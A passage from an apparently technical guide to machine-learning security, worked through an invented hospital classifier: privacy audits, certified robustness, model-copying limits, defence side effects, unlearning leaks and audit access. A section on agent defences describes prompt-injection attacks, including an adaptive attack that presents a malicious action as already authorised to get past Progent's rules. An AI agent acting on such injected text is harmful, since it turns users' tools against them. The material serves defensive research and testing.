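If $\delta=0$, each guess is right with a probability of at most $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$. Steinke and colleagues prove that the guesses can be treated as independent for this purpose, although they all concern the same model. With 95% confidence, the number of correct guesses out of $k$ is therefore at most

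$$k\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}+\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 20}{2}}.$$

An auditor who gets 450 of 500 guesses right can conclude that $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.7. The number of guesses limits how large a lower bound an audit can prove. An auditor who gets all of 100 guesses right can conclude only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 3.5, and so can't refute a claim that it is 4.

In their own test, Steinke and colleagues measured $\varepsilon\ge1.8$ for a classifier with a proved limit of 4. Their auditor could see the parameters after every training step. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) defines a black-box auditor as one who can only insert records and observe the finished model. Steinke and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the standard proof for DP-SGD can't be improved for an attacker who sees every step.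 The hospital's customers see much less, so even their best attack may reveal much less than the proved limit allows. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) aims to remove the need for even one special training run.

Audits of this kind show that something is wrong but not where. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, look inside the program instead. They run it on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers, and replay the first run's noisy outputs in the second. Any step that is supposed to depend only on those outputs should then do the same thing in both runs, so a difference reveals a leak. They also check whether the record changed any quantity by more than the limit used to set the amount of noise.

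They found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries, although they stopped at the first bug in each implementation. One program used the original data instead of a version with the extreme values removed. Another used its privacy allowance twice but recorded it once, so the true $\varepsilon$ could be double the reported figure. Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, used the exact number of training records in its calculations. This is harmless if the guarantee concerns replacing one record with another, because the number stays the same. If the guarantee concerns adding or removing a record, the number is private, though the leak matters mainly for small datasets. The hospital should therefore find out which definition its library uses. Finding no bugs doesn't prove that a library is correct, because the faulty step may run only on data that nobody tried.

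### Randomised smoothing

Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a given size can alter a model's prediction. Randomised smoothing is the most common way to obtain it for large image classifiers. To classify an X-ray, the hospital would make many copies of it, add different random noise to each, and return the diagnosis the classifier gives most often. The noise in each pixel is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.

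Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common diagnosis on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the answer stays the same for every change with a straight-line length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The runner-up's probability can't exceed $1-p_A$, which gives the simpler radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains. With $\sigma=0.5$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and $p_A$ at least 0.99,

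$$R=0.5\times2.326\approx1.16.$$

This works because an attacker's change of length $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around the X-ray by only $d$, which limits how many copies can get a different diagnosis. In the worst case, the classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the change, and every copy beyond it gets a different diagnosis. The share of copies with the original diagnosis then falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$. In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers it from 99% to 91%, and a change of length 1.16 lowers it to 50%, at which point the majority diagnosis can change. Without more information about the classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius.

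The hospital has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. If 688 noisy copies all get the same diagnosis, it can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99. Each certified diagnosis therefore takes hundreds of runs of the classifier, and there is still a small chance that the radius is wrong. The classifier also has to work on noisy images, and the noise could easily hide a faint shadow on a lung. According to *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024), this means training the classifier from scratch or using another program to remove the noise first. A larger $\sigma$ increases the radius only if the classifier remains consistent on noisier images.

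Even a radius of 1.16 is too small for the hospital's claim, which lets an attacker change every pixel by 4/255. On an X-ray with 10,000 pixels, such a change can have a length of $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times4/255\approx1.57$. With a million pixels, the length can reach 15.7, and a radius of 1.16 covers changes of only about 0.3/255 to every pixel. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) takes its title from this problem. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to add the noise after reducing the image to fewer numbers, and to certify against other kinds of change.

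Cropping an X-ray or replacing it with another patient's usually changes it by far more than 1.16, so the certificate doesn't apply. The certificate also shows only that a diagnosis is stable, and a wrong diagnosis can be very stable. The hospital should report certified accuracy, which is the share of test X-rays that the classifier gets right with a large enough radius. If certified accuracy is 62% and accuracy under the strongest attack is 83%, the true robust accuracy is between the two, provided both figures are for the smoothed classifier and the same permitted changes.

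### Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's decisions

Some defences against prompt injection prevent malicious text from determining what an agent does, without trying to recognise the text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares several such designs, including CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025.

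In CaMeL, a language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program to carry it out. A second language model reads emails and web pages for the program, but it can't send messages or use other tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, labels every piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks these labels before each action.

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's assistant to send a patient's report to the address in a colleague's email. The program finds the email, reads the address, and sends the report. Hidden instructions in the email can't add another step, but they could supply a false address. If the hospital's policy allows patient files to go only to addresses from its own directory, the interpreter will stop the program because the address is labeled as coming from the email.

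This guarantee depends on correct labels and policies, not on a model's ability to resist persuasion. If the doctor pastes text from a stranger into the request, CaMeL treats that text as trusted. Some tasks also require untrusted text to influence an action, such as adding a meeting to a calendar if an email proposes one. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but the user may get tired of the questions and approve everything. CaMeL doesn't try to prevent a malicious document from producing a misleading summary. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two ways private data could leak indirectly, one of them through error messages.

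On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. No attack within its threat model succeeded, but the benchmark's attacks were not adapted to CaMeL.

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues reported an adaptive test of another design, Progent, which checks each proposed action against a list of rules. The checks themselves are mechanical, but a language model writes the rules and can relax them as the agent works. The adaptive attack tried to exploit this by describing the malicious action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. These are averages over three runs:

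| AgentDojo setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one, probably because its milder wording was less likely to persuade the agent. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try it on the undefended agent, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack. The office tasks can't show whether Progent blocks attacks, since none succeeded there even without it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed by about two-fifths and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

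The test used eight user tasks per setting and no automated search for better attacks. It has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company builds security tools on this kind of design. The researchers present the result as preliminary. They did not test CaMeL, so the result provides little evidence about it. A harder test would look for attacks that succeed using only actions the rules allow.

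### Why copying has no comparable guarantee

An attacker can use every unaltered answer from a model as a labelled example. The hypothetical hospital trained its classifier on 50,000 labelled X-rays, and an attacker can use its interface to label up to 100,000 more. If ordinary training can produce the classifier from the hospital's examples, it can probably produce a good copy from the attacker's. To prevent copying, the hospital would have to give wrong answers to customers who send ordinary X-rays.

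Learning theory makes the argument exact for simple models. Suppose the original is one of $N$ possible models, and the attacker finds one that matches its answers on $n$ random inputs. With probability at least $1-\beta$, this copy will disagree with the original on at most a share $\alpha$ of new inputs from the same population if

$$n\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\ln N+\ln\frac1\beta\Big).$$

For a model that can be described in 1,000 bits, about 14,000 queries are enough for 95% agreement with 99% confidence. The formula far overestimates the queries needed for large networks, giving figures in the hundreds of millions. It also holds only if the attacker can find a matching model, however long that takes.

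A guarantee against copying would therefore have to show that the search takes too long. Cryptography relies on functions that are believed to be this hard to learn from examples. But an owner who trained a model on ordinary examples has already shown that a very similar function can be learned that way.

The owner could instead watch for suspicious queries. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) calls such a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can copy the model. It proves that no efficient defence can be both complete and sound for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent.

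The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise takes an impractical amount of computation to solve. The task is to recover a secret string of bits from many equations about it, some of which are wrong. Cryptographers believe the assumption is true. If it is, an attacker can disguise queries so that no efficient monitor can distinguish them from an honest customer's. The attacker can still learn from the answers because they know how the queries were disguised. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) introduced this technique.

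The theorem rules out a general promise that monitoring will stop copying without restricting honest customers. It doesn't show that an attacker could copy the hospital's classifier this way, because it covers decision trees and monitors that look only at queries, and the classifier is a deep network for X-rays. The disguise is also easiest when the features of an input vary independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are usually similar.

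Weaker guarantees are possible. *QUEEN* (2024) alters some answers and proves a limit on how accurately an attacker can recover the true probabilities. The attacker may not need those probabilities, since labels are enough for distillation. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) makes customers' computers solve a puzzle before they can read an answer, with harder puzzles for accounts whose queries reveal more. The answers stay intact, and copying is still possible but takes more computation. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) studies how much usefulness an owner must give up to hinder an attacker, and leaves general limits as an open problem. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues still considered the theory inadequate for establishing such limits.

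### What each guarantee protects

| Method | Protects | Attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | One training record | Sees the model, may know all other records, and has unlimited computing power | Accuracy: 76% on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8$, compared with 94% for an undefended model |
| Randomised smoothing | One prediction | Knows the model fully, but can change the input only within the radius | Hundreds of runs per prediction, and lower accuracy |
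| CaMeL | An agent's choice of actions | Controls what the agent reads, but not the user's request, the labels or the policies | 77% of tasks completed instead of 84%, with almost three times as many tokens |

None of these can replace another. Differential privacy doesn't stop a small change to an X-ray from making the classifier miss pneumonia, and a smoothed classifier may still reveal whose X-rays it was trained on. The hospital could use both methods, because adding noise to new X-rays uses no training data and so doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The classifier would probably lose accuracy from both the noise added during training and the noise added to each X-ray it classifies. Neither method would support the hospital's claim about copying, which would still have to rely on tests within a stated query limit.

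## Checking whether a defence opens another weakness

Suppose the invented hospital's classifier fails the manipulation test, so the hospital uses adversarial training to produce a new model, which passes. The hospital can no longer rely on its earlier membership-inference test of the old model, because the new model has learned different parameters from the same patients' X-rays.

### Robust training can expose training records

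Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, gave the first clear example of this problem. They ran membership inference on image classifiers trained with six methods for resisting small changes to the input images. Three of the methods, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, train the model on altered images found by an attack. The other three calculate how badly any permitted change could affect the model and train it to reduce that worst case.

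The simplest attack guessed "member" if the model was confident enough about the correct label. A second attack first altered the image with PGD and then looked at the model's confidence. For the methods that calculate a worst case, a third attack used the lowest confidence that the calculation allowed. Half of the images were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the accuracies of the best attack on each model:

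| Images | Ordinary training | Training on attacked images (three methods) | Training on a calculated worst case (three methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale faces | 55.9% | 64–69% | 64–76% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 57.1% | 59–64% | 51–53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 67–76% | Too large to train |

The three worst-case methods reduced the risk on pictures of clothes, although the paper's summary states that all six methods increased it. Song and colleagues attribute the reduction to a poor fit, since those models classified less than 90% of their training images correctly. When they used one of the methods on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which was small enough for the model to fit, the attack's accuracy rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%.

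Robust training tries to keep the prediction the same everywhere close to an image, but it can do this only for the images it has. Under PGD, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model classified 96.1% of its training images correctly and only 46.6% of new ones. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model withstands PGD would therefore be right

$$\frac{96.1\%+(100\%-46.6\%)}{2}\approx 74.7\%$$

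of the time, almost as often as the best attack in the table. Checking only whether the model classifies the unaltered image correctly would give 56.4%.

Song and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. They removed ten training images, retrained the model, and measured how much its confidence in those images changed. They did this six times, covering 60 images. The robust model's confidence changed more than the ordinary model's, so its predictions depended more on individual training records. Leakage also grew with the size of the changes the model learned to resist. The best attack was right 66.5% of the time at a limit of 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 (the invented hospital's limit), and 75.7% at 8/255.

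### Stronger attacks confirm the result

Those accuracies are averages, so they don't show whether an attacker can confidently identify anyone. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with LiRA. They trained 128 models with each method and attacked ten of them, using the rest as shadow models. TRADES trains a model to give similar answers to an image and its altered version, while AWP slightly changes the parameters during adversarial training.

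| Training method | Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 8.2% | 34.2% |
| Adversarial training | 82.2% | 23.8% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 80.0% | 17.9% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 82.6% | 10.6% | 39.9% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, adversarial training nearly tripled the share of CIFAR-10 members that the attack found, so the stronger test confirms the earlier result. Li and colleagues also estimated memorisation scores for 5,000 CIFAR-100 images and found that adversarial training generally raised them.

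AWP leaked less than half as much as plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at about the same ordinary accuracy. Its leakage varied so much between models that it may have been no greater than that of ordinary training. Li and colleagues conclude that greater robustness doesn't have to mean greater leakage among adversarially trained models. This is compatible with the results of Song and colleagues, who increased the limit within one method instead of comparing methods. A hospital that needs robustness should therefore test several ways of achieving it.

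Some changes improve both robustness and privacy. Song and colleagues added a penalty that made the model treat original and altered faces more alike. Accuracy on new faces altered by an attacker rose from 77.6% to 88.5%, and the accuracy of the best membership attack fell from 68.8% to 63.1%, though the model still leaked more membership information than one with ordinary training.

A developer can't predict such effects from the gap between training and test accuracy. Across CIFAR-10 models trained with different data augmentations, this gap correlated at 0.71 with the success of a simple confidence attack, but only at 0.22 with LiRA's. The effects can also reverse on other data. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards less extreme probabilities, reduced the share of training-set members found from 8.2% to 5.2% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 34.2% to 39.2% on CIFAR-100.

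The hospital should compare several models trained with the defence and several trained without it. A difference between two single models could be due to chance, because LiRA can be unstable, as Jebreel and Sánchez found.

### Predicting side effects

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, tried to explain such side effects in general. They propose that overfitting and memorisation cause most of them, and list eight factors that influence one or both, such as the size of the training set, the size of the model, and the distance from training records to the decision boundary. For each attack, they recorded whether it becomes more or less effective as a factor increases. For each defence, they recorded either the same thing or how the defence changes the factor.

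To predict a side effect, a developer looks for factors that the defence changes and that also affect the attack. If the defence changes a factor in the direction that helps the attack, the attack should become easier. For example, DP-SGD, a differentially private training method, moves training records closer to the decision boundary. Adversarial examples are easier to find for records near the boundary, so private training should make the model easier to manipulate.

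The factors that a defence and an attack share often give conflicting predictions, so the developer has to decide which one matters most. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors in the paper's table. Four of them, including the distance to the decision boundary, predict less leakage. The method correctly predicts more leakage only if the developer gives priority to how differently the model treats members and non-members. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan recommend this priority for privacy attacks, but they already knew the result. Because the method depends on this judgement, it can help a developer decide what to test but can't replace the test.

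Their survey covers seven defences and eight risks, including unfair treatment of groups of people. They found 14 combinations that nobody had studied, one of which was the effect of differential privacy on model copying. They tested predictions for two of the 14, which they chose because they already had the code:

- Training a model to treat groups equally should make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from the model's answer. On census records with ten attributes, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30 attributes there was no clear difference, which they had also predicted.
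- Explanations should reveal facts about the training data as a whole. With 15 attributes, an attack on one type of explanation could tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training set in 81% of cases. The experiment had no comparison with an attack on the predictions alone, so it doesn't show how much the explanations added.

Both predictions were right, but two successes are little evidence for a rule meant to cover 56 combinations. The rule also had too few relevant factors to predict several effects on poisoning and copying.

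### When two defences interfere with each other

A developer who needs protection against several attacks may want to combine defences. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a quick way to predict whether a second defence will disable the first:

1. If both act at the same stage (before, during or after training), they conflict if the second changes the whole model or the whole training set, because this can undo the first.
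2. If they act at different stages, they conflict if the first relies on a weakness that the second removes.

Watermarking is an example of the second kind of conflict. Many watermarks are backdoors that the owner plants on purpose, and they work only if the model learns a few unusual examples. Adversarial training and DP-SGD both reduce the influence of such examples, so they can erase the owner's evidence that somebody copied the model. One remedy is to make the watermark with larger input changes than adversarial training protects against. Another is to identify a copy by how it behaves on the original model's training data, which was compatible with both defences in earlier experiments.

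Duddu, Zhang and Asokan tested their rules on 30 new combinations of defences, using small classifiers for clothes and faces. The rules had a balanced accuracy of 86% (guessing would give 50%). A simpler rule, that defences are compatible whenever they act at different stages, scored 36%. The scores were 90% and 40% on eight combinations from earlier research, but that research had guided the rules' design, so the 30 new combinations are better evidence.

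The rules predict only whether each defence will still work as intended. They don't account for the combined loss of accuracy, which could make a diagnostic model useless, and they don't replace testing against attacks that neither defence was meant to stop.

### Private training and altered inputs

The evidence is mixed on whether private training makes a model easier to manipulate. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan cite experiments in which records were closer to the decision boundary in models trained with DP-SGD. Those models looked robust only because of gradient masking, and attacks that didn't use gradients still worked. They also cite Bu and Zhang, who obtained robust models with DP-SGD by choosing its settings carefully. If the invented hospital adopts DP-SGD, it should run both Square Attack and PGD, and repeat them whenever it changes the noise or the clipping length.

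Private training may also help against poisoning, because it limits the influence of any one record. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan count private training as compatible with defences against poisoning, based on several studies. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan are more cautious in their earlier survey, citing evidence that the benefit came from particular noise and clipping settings. A hospital that lets customers submit training data would have to test whether private training reduces poisoning in its own model.

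The hospital could also combine DP-SGD with adversarial training. One method averages the gradients from several altered copies of a record before clipping the result, so the copies together have no more influence than one record. The privacy guarantee still holds, but Duddu, Zhang and Asokan cite work by Hayes and colleagues in which the combination generalised worse. Pretraining on public data can reduce this effect.

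A defence may use the mathematics of differential privacy without protecting training records. Lecuyer and colleagues add noise inside a network to prove that small changes to an input's pixels can't alter the network's prediction. This guarantee doesn't limit how much any training record can influence the model. Song and colleagues found that this method, too, made membership inference more accurate.

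### Deleting a record can reveal it

Suppose a patient asks the invented hospital to delete an X-ray, and the hospital retrains its classifier without it. An attacker may have saved the old model's predictions and can compare them with the new model's. If confidence in the correct diagnosis falls from 99% to 88% for this X-ray and hardly changes for others, the attacker can infer that the hospital deleted it. The attacker doesn't need to train a shadow model without the record, because the new model already serves as one.

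*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) tested this comparison with black-box access to both models. The attack had an AUC of 0.89 even against a model that generalised well, and deletion caused the most additional privacy loss in such models. Good generalisation therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can query both versions, although it usually makes membership inference harder.

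Attackers can sometimes recover the deleted record itself. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that they can fully reconstruct a record deleted from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar stored record. Deletion changes answers only for inputs that were closest to the deleted record, so attackers can use those changes to locate it. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) extends the idea to deep networks, recovering features of deleted examples by comparing the models before and after deletion.

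Deleting some people's data can also expose the data of those who remain. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for certain tasks, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions. This can happen even if the system retrains perfectly after each deletion, and even though the same task would be secure without deletions. The proof covers specially chosen tasks, so it doesn't follow that the attack would work on an X-ray classifier.

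Retraining may fail to protect a deleted record even if the attacker sees only later models. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) points out that people may decide whether to delete their data after looking at a published model. Suppose patient B withdraws only if the first model reveals that patient A took part. Even after A's record is deleted, an attacker who can tell whether the next model was trained on B's X-ray could learn something about A. Faster deletion methods can also leak information about deleted records through partial results saved from earlier training.

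*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists several countermeasures, including returning only the most likely classes, delaying deletions and using differential privacy. Chourasia and Shah argue that protecting existing records is necessary for protecting deleted ones, which is a reason to use differential privacy from the start. However, the total $\varepsilon$ for a record grows with each new model trained on it. If the hospital trains two models with $\varepsilon=1$ each, a patient whose X-ray is in both has a total $\varepsilon$ of up to 2. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring $\delta$, this raises the upper limit on the share of members an attack can find from 0.27% to 0.74%.

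### Making the answers less informative

Copying and membership inference both use the model's answers, so hiding or distorting those answers might hinder both attacks. Song and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. Raising $T$ makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the predicted class. On robust classifiers of faces and clothes, higher values of $T$ made their membership attacks less accurate.

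This would not help the invented hospital, because its classifier has only two classes. If $p$ is the original probability of a diagnosis and $p'$ the one after scaling, then

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac1T\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $T=4$, a probability of 99% becomes 76% and one of 95% becomes 68%. The X-rays' order by probability doesn't change, so an attacker who lowers the threshold to match will accuse the same patients. With more than two classes, the order can change, but an attacker who sees all the probabilities and knows $T$ can still undo the scaling.

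Temperature scaling also does little against copying. An attacker who solves for the weights of a logistic regression recovers each weight divided by $T$, and the copy still gives every patient the same diagnosis as the original. Song and colleagues measured only membership inference, so their experiment isn't evidence that temperature scaling also protects against copying.

Returning only the diagnosis removes more information and makes both attacks harder, including the version that compares models before and after a deletion. It doesn't stop them, because distillation and some membership attacks need only labels. The label-only attack that Aerni and colleagues used against HAMP takes 18 queries per image, so an attacker could run it on more than 5,000 X-rays within the hospital's limit of 100,000 queries.

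### What the hospital should test again

The matrix below covers defences the invented hospital might adopt. "Cited" means the evidence comes from studies reviewed by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan. The hospital should also test the unstudied combinations, because a lack of research isn't evidence of safety.

| Defence | Manipulation | Membership inference | Training-data extraction | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
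| Adversarial training | Helps; measured under strong attacks | Usually worse; LiRA finds up to three times as many members on CIFAR-10 | Worse (cited) | Worse (cited); cause unknown |
| DP-SGD | Mixed (cited); gradient masking possible | Proved limit, if $\varepsilon$ is small | Proved limit, if $\varepsilon$ is small | No study found by the survey |
| Removing unusual training records | Can help detect altered inputs (cited) | Worse for some remaining records | No study found by the survey | No study found by the survey |
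| Deleting a record and retraining | No evidence here | Worse if the attacker has answers from both models | Shown for nearest-neighbour classifiers; features recovered from deep networks | No evidence here |
| Returning only the diagnosis | Attacks need more queries | Harder, but label-only attacks work | No direct test here | Attacks need more queries; distillation still works |
| Watermarking | No study found by the survey | Predicted to be worse; untested | Predicted to be worse; untested | Can help prove copying; adversarial training or DP-SGD may erase it |

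A fair re-test after adversarial training needs shadow models trained in the same way. With ten PGD steps for every ordinary training step, each model takes about 11 times as long to train, or 88 hours instead of eight. The attacker in the hospital's claim, who has one graphics processor for three months, could train about 25 shadow models instead of 270. The hospital should run RMIA as well as LiRA, because RMIA was designed for attackers with few shadow models. It should also run the membership attack that first alters each X-ray with PGD.

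## Testing a deployed system and reporting the result

The tests described so far work best for someone who can copy the model, retrain it and inspect its internals. An outsider testing a live service usually cannot do any of these things. Customers also interact with more than the model itself. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count the prompts, filters, stored memories, tools, monitoring and human operators around a language model as parts of the system.

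### What changes when the target is live

The model behind the interface may not be the one the developer tested. Developers often quantise a model to save memory, storing its parameters less precisely, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that quantisation can make a model less robust. They also cite work in which a language model seemed harmless at full precision but became harmful once quantised. If the invented hospital tested its classifier at full precision and serves an 8-bit version, it needs to repeat the tests on that version.

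Unannounced updates can also spoil a comparison. Suppose a tester attacks an assistant without a filter on Monday and with the filter on Friday, and the developer patches the model on Wednesday. The tester will credit the filter with the effect of the patch. Alternating between the two settings all week avoids this mistake.

The tester should also send a fixed set of reference inputs at the start and end of each session. If the hospital's classifier is deterministic, any change in the probabilities it returns for the same X-ray means that somebody has changed the system. Unchanged probabilities are weaker evidence that the system stayed the same, because an update may affect only other inputs.

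Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester has to compare success rates rather than individual responses. Suppose an attack works in 30 of 100 attempts on Monday and 20 of 100 on Friday. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. If the attack worked in 300 of 1,000 attempts on Monday and 200 of 1,000 on Friday, chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap.

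Rate limits affect how to interpret a failed attack. At one query per second, the 100,000 queries in the hospital's claims take about 28 hours. At 1,000 per day, they take 100 days, longer than the three months the attacker has. A daily limit would hinder an attacker with one account, but it wouldn't make the classifier more robust. The hospital should run the full attack on a private copy without the limit, and report separately how much the limit slows an attacker. Similarly, if the service suspends the tester's account, the tester should record that the monitoring worked, then continue from an exempt account to test the model.

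A successful privacy attack on a live service can expose real people's data. Testers should plant invented records, send any stolen data only to addresses they control, and stop if a real person's data appears. One extracted record is enough to prove a leak, and the developer can measure its extent internally.

### A working order

1. Get written permission from everyone whose systems the test will touch. The hospital can't authorise an attack on the company that hosts its classifier. The permission should state the accounts, dates and methods, and who can stop the test.
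2. Record the version, the date, the settings and everything the interface returns. Ask the developer to keep a frozen copy so that others can repeat the test.
3. Test the components separately where access allows, for example the model without its filter. This shows which part stopped an attack.
4. Attack the whole system, combining attacks and adapting them to its defences.
5. Repeat the test after every update that could affect the result.
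6. Report any weakness to the developer privately, and agree on a date for publication.

Because developers often patch a model against the particular attack that somebody reported, a re-test should include new attacks as well.

Fixing a model can take longer than fixing ordinary software because the developer may have to retrain it. But if the tester waits indefinitely to publish, customers will remain unaware of the risk. If the developer can't fix the weakness by the agreed date, the tester can publish the type of attack and its success rate but withhold the inputs that make it work.

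### How much access a rigorous test needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access:

| Access | What the tester gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the tester sends |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any attack or analysis on the model without copying its parameters |
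| White-box | Full access, including a copy of the parameters |
| Outside-the-box | Information such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results |

They argue that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out without further assumptions. The result also depends on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. A black-box auditor also can't examine a filter and a model separately. With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients, alter the model's internal activity, and fine-tune the model to see whether a supposedly removed ability returns. In several studies they cite, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid most of a language model's safety training.

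Casper and colleagues also expect white-box access to provide better evidence that a failure won't occur. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. Neutral answers to some test questions would be weak evidence that it doesn't. The evidence would be stronger if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. But an auditor can show only that the classifiers they tried failed. A better one might succeed, just as a better attack might succeed after others have failed.

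*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as a minimum because black-box tests work on any kind of model, show how the system would behave in practice, and carry fewer risks than tests with stronger access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Black-box access is enough to test the hospital's copying claim, provided the auditor also has the attacker's other resources. It is less suitable for the manipulation claim, because an auditor with the parameters can find weaknesses that a query attack misses. Even an auditor with the parameters can't test the privacy claim without knowing which X-rays the hospital trained on, because that information is needed to check which guesses are correct.

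Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets, or leak a model that other people could then misuse. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

- The developer can let auditors run their tests remotely without downloading the parameters. Auditors could develop the tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones.
- Auditors can work at the developer's premises, as more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries do at nuclear sites for the International Atomic Energy Agency.
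- Contracts and laws can impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

Remote access is safe only if the answers don't reveal the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor could reconstruct the parameters from some internal quantities, and for a linear model one gradient is enough. An interface that runs the auditor's attack and returns only the altered X-rays and the robust accuracy would reveal much less, but it would make a failed attack harder to diagnose. On-site work avoids this trade-off but costs more. Casper and colleagues also say that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

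### What outsiders receive and what protects them

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted rules for AI audits. As far as the public knew, developers of leading commercial models had voluntarily given outside auditors black-box access and limited documentation. An audit report should state what access the auditors had, because "independently tested" could mean anything from a week of queries to a full inspection.

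European law has since given some public bodies a stronger right to information. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, national authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documentation held under the EU's AI Act. They go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the developer if necessary. University researchers don't have this right, and it covers information and documentation, not access to a model for testing attacks.

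Researchers acting without an invitation also face legal risks. Terms of use may forbid what these tests involve, such as automated queries, attempts to bypass safeguards, or training a copy of the model. In many countries, unauthorised access to a computer system is also a crime, and good intentions may not be a defence. A developer can reduce the risk by offering a safe harbour, a public promise not to sue or suspend testers who follow stated rules. This promise binds only the developer, so it can't waive the rights of a patient whose record the tester extracts, and it may not prevent a prosecution. Written permission for a particular test is safer than a general statement that the developer welcomes research.

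### What NIST recommends

The report by Vassilev and colleagues includes an index of attacks, grouped by the kind of damage they do and whether the target makes predictions or generates content. Each attack has an identifier, which helps testers who use different names for the same thing:

| Attack | Name and identifier in the NIST index | Wording in Article 15 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Evasion, NISTAML.022 | "adversarial examples or model evasion" |
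| Poisoning of training data | Data poisoning, NISTAML.013 | "data poisoning" |
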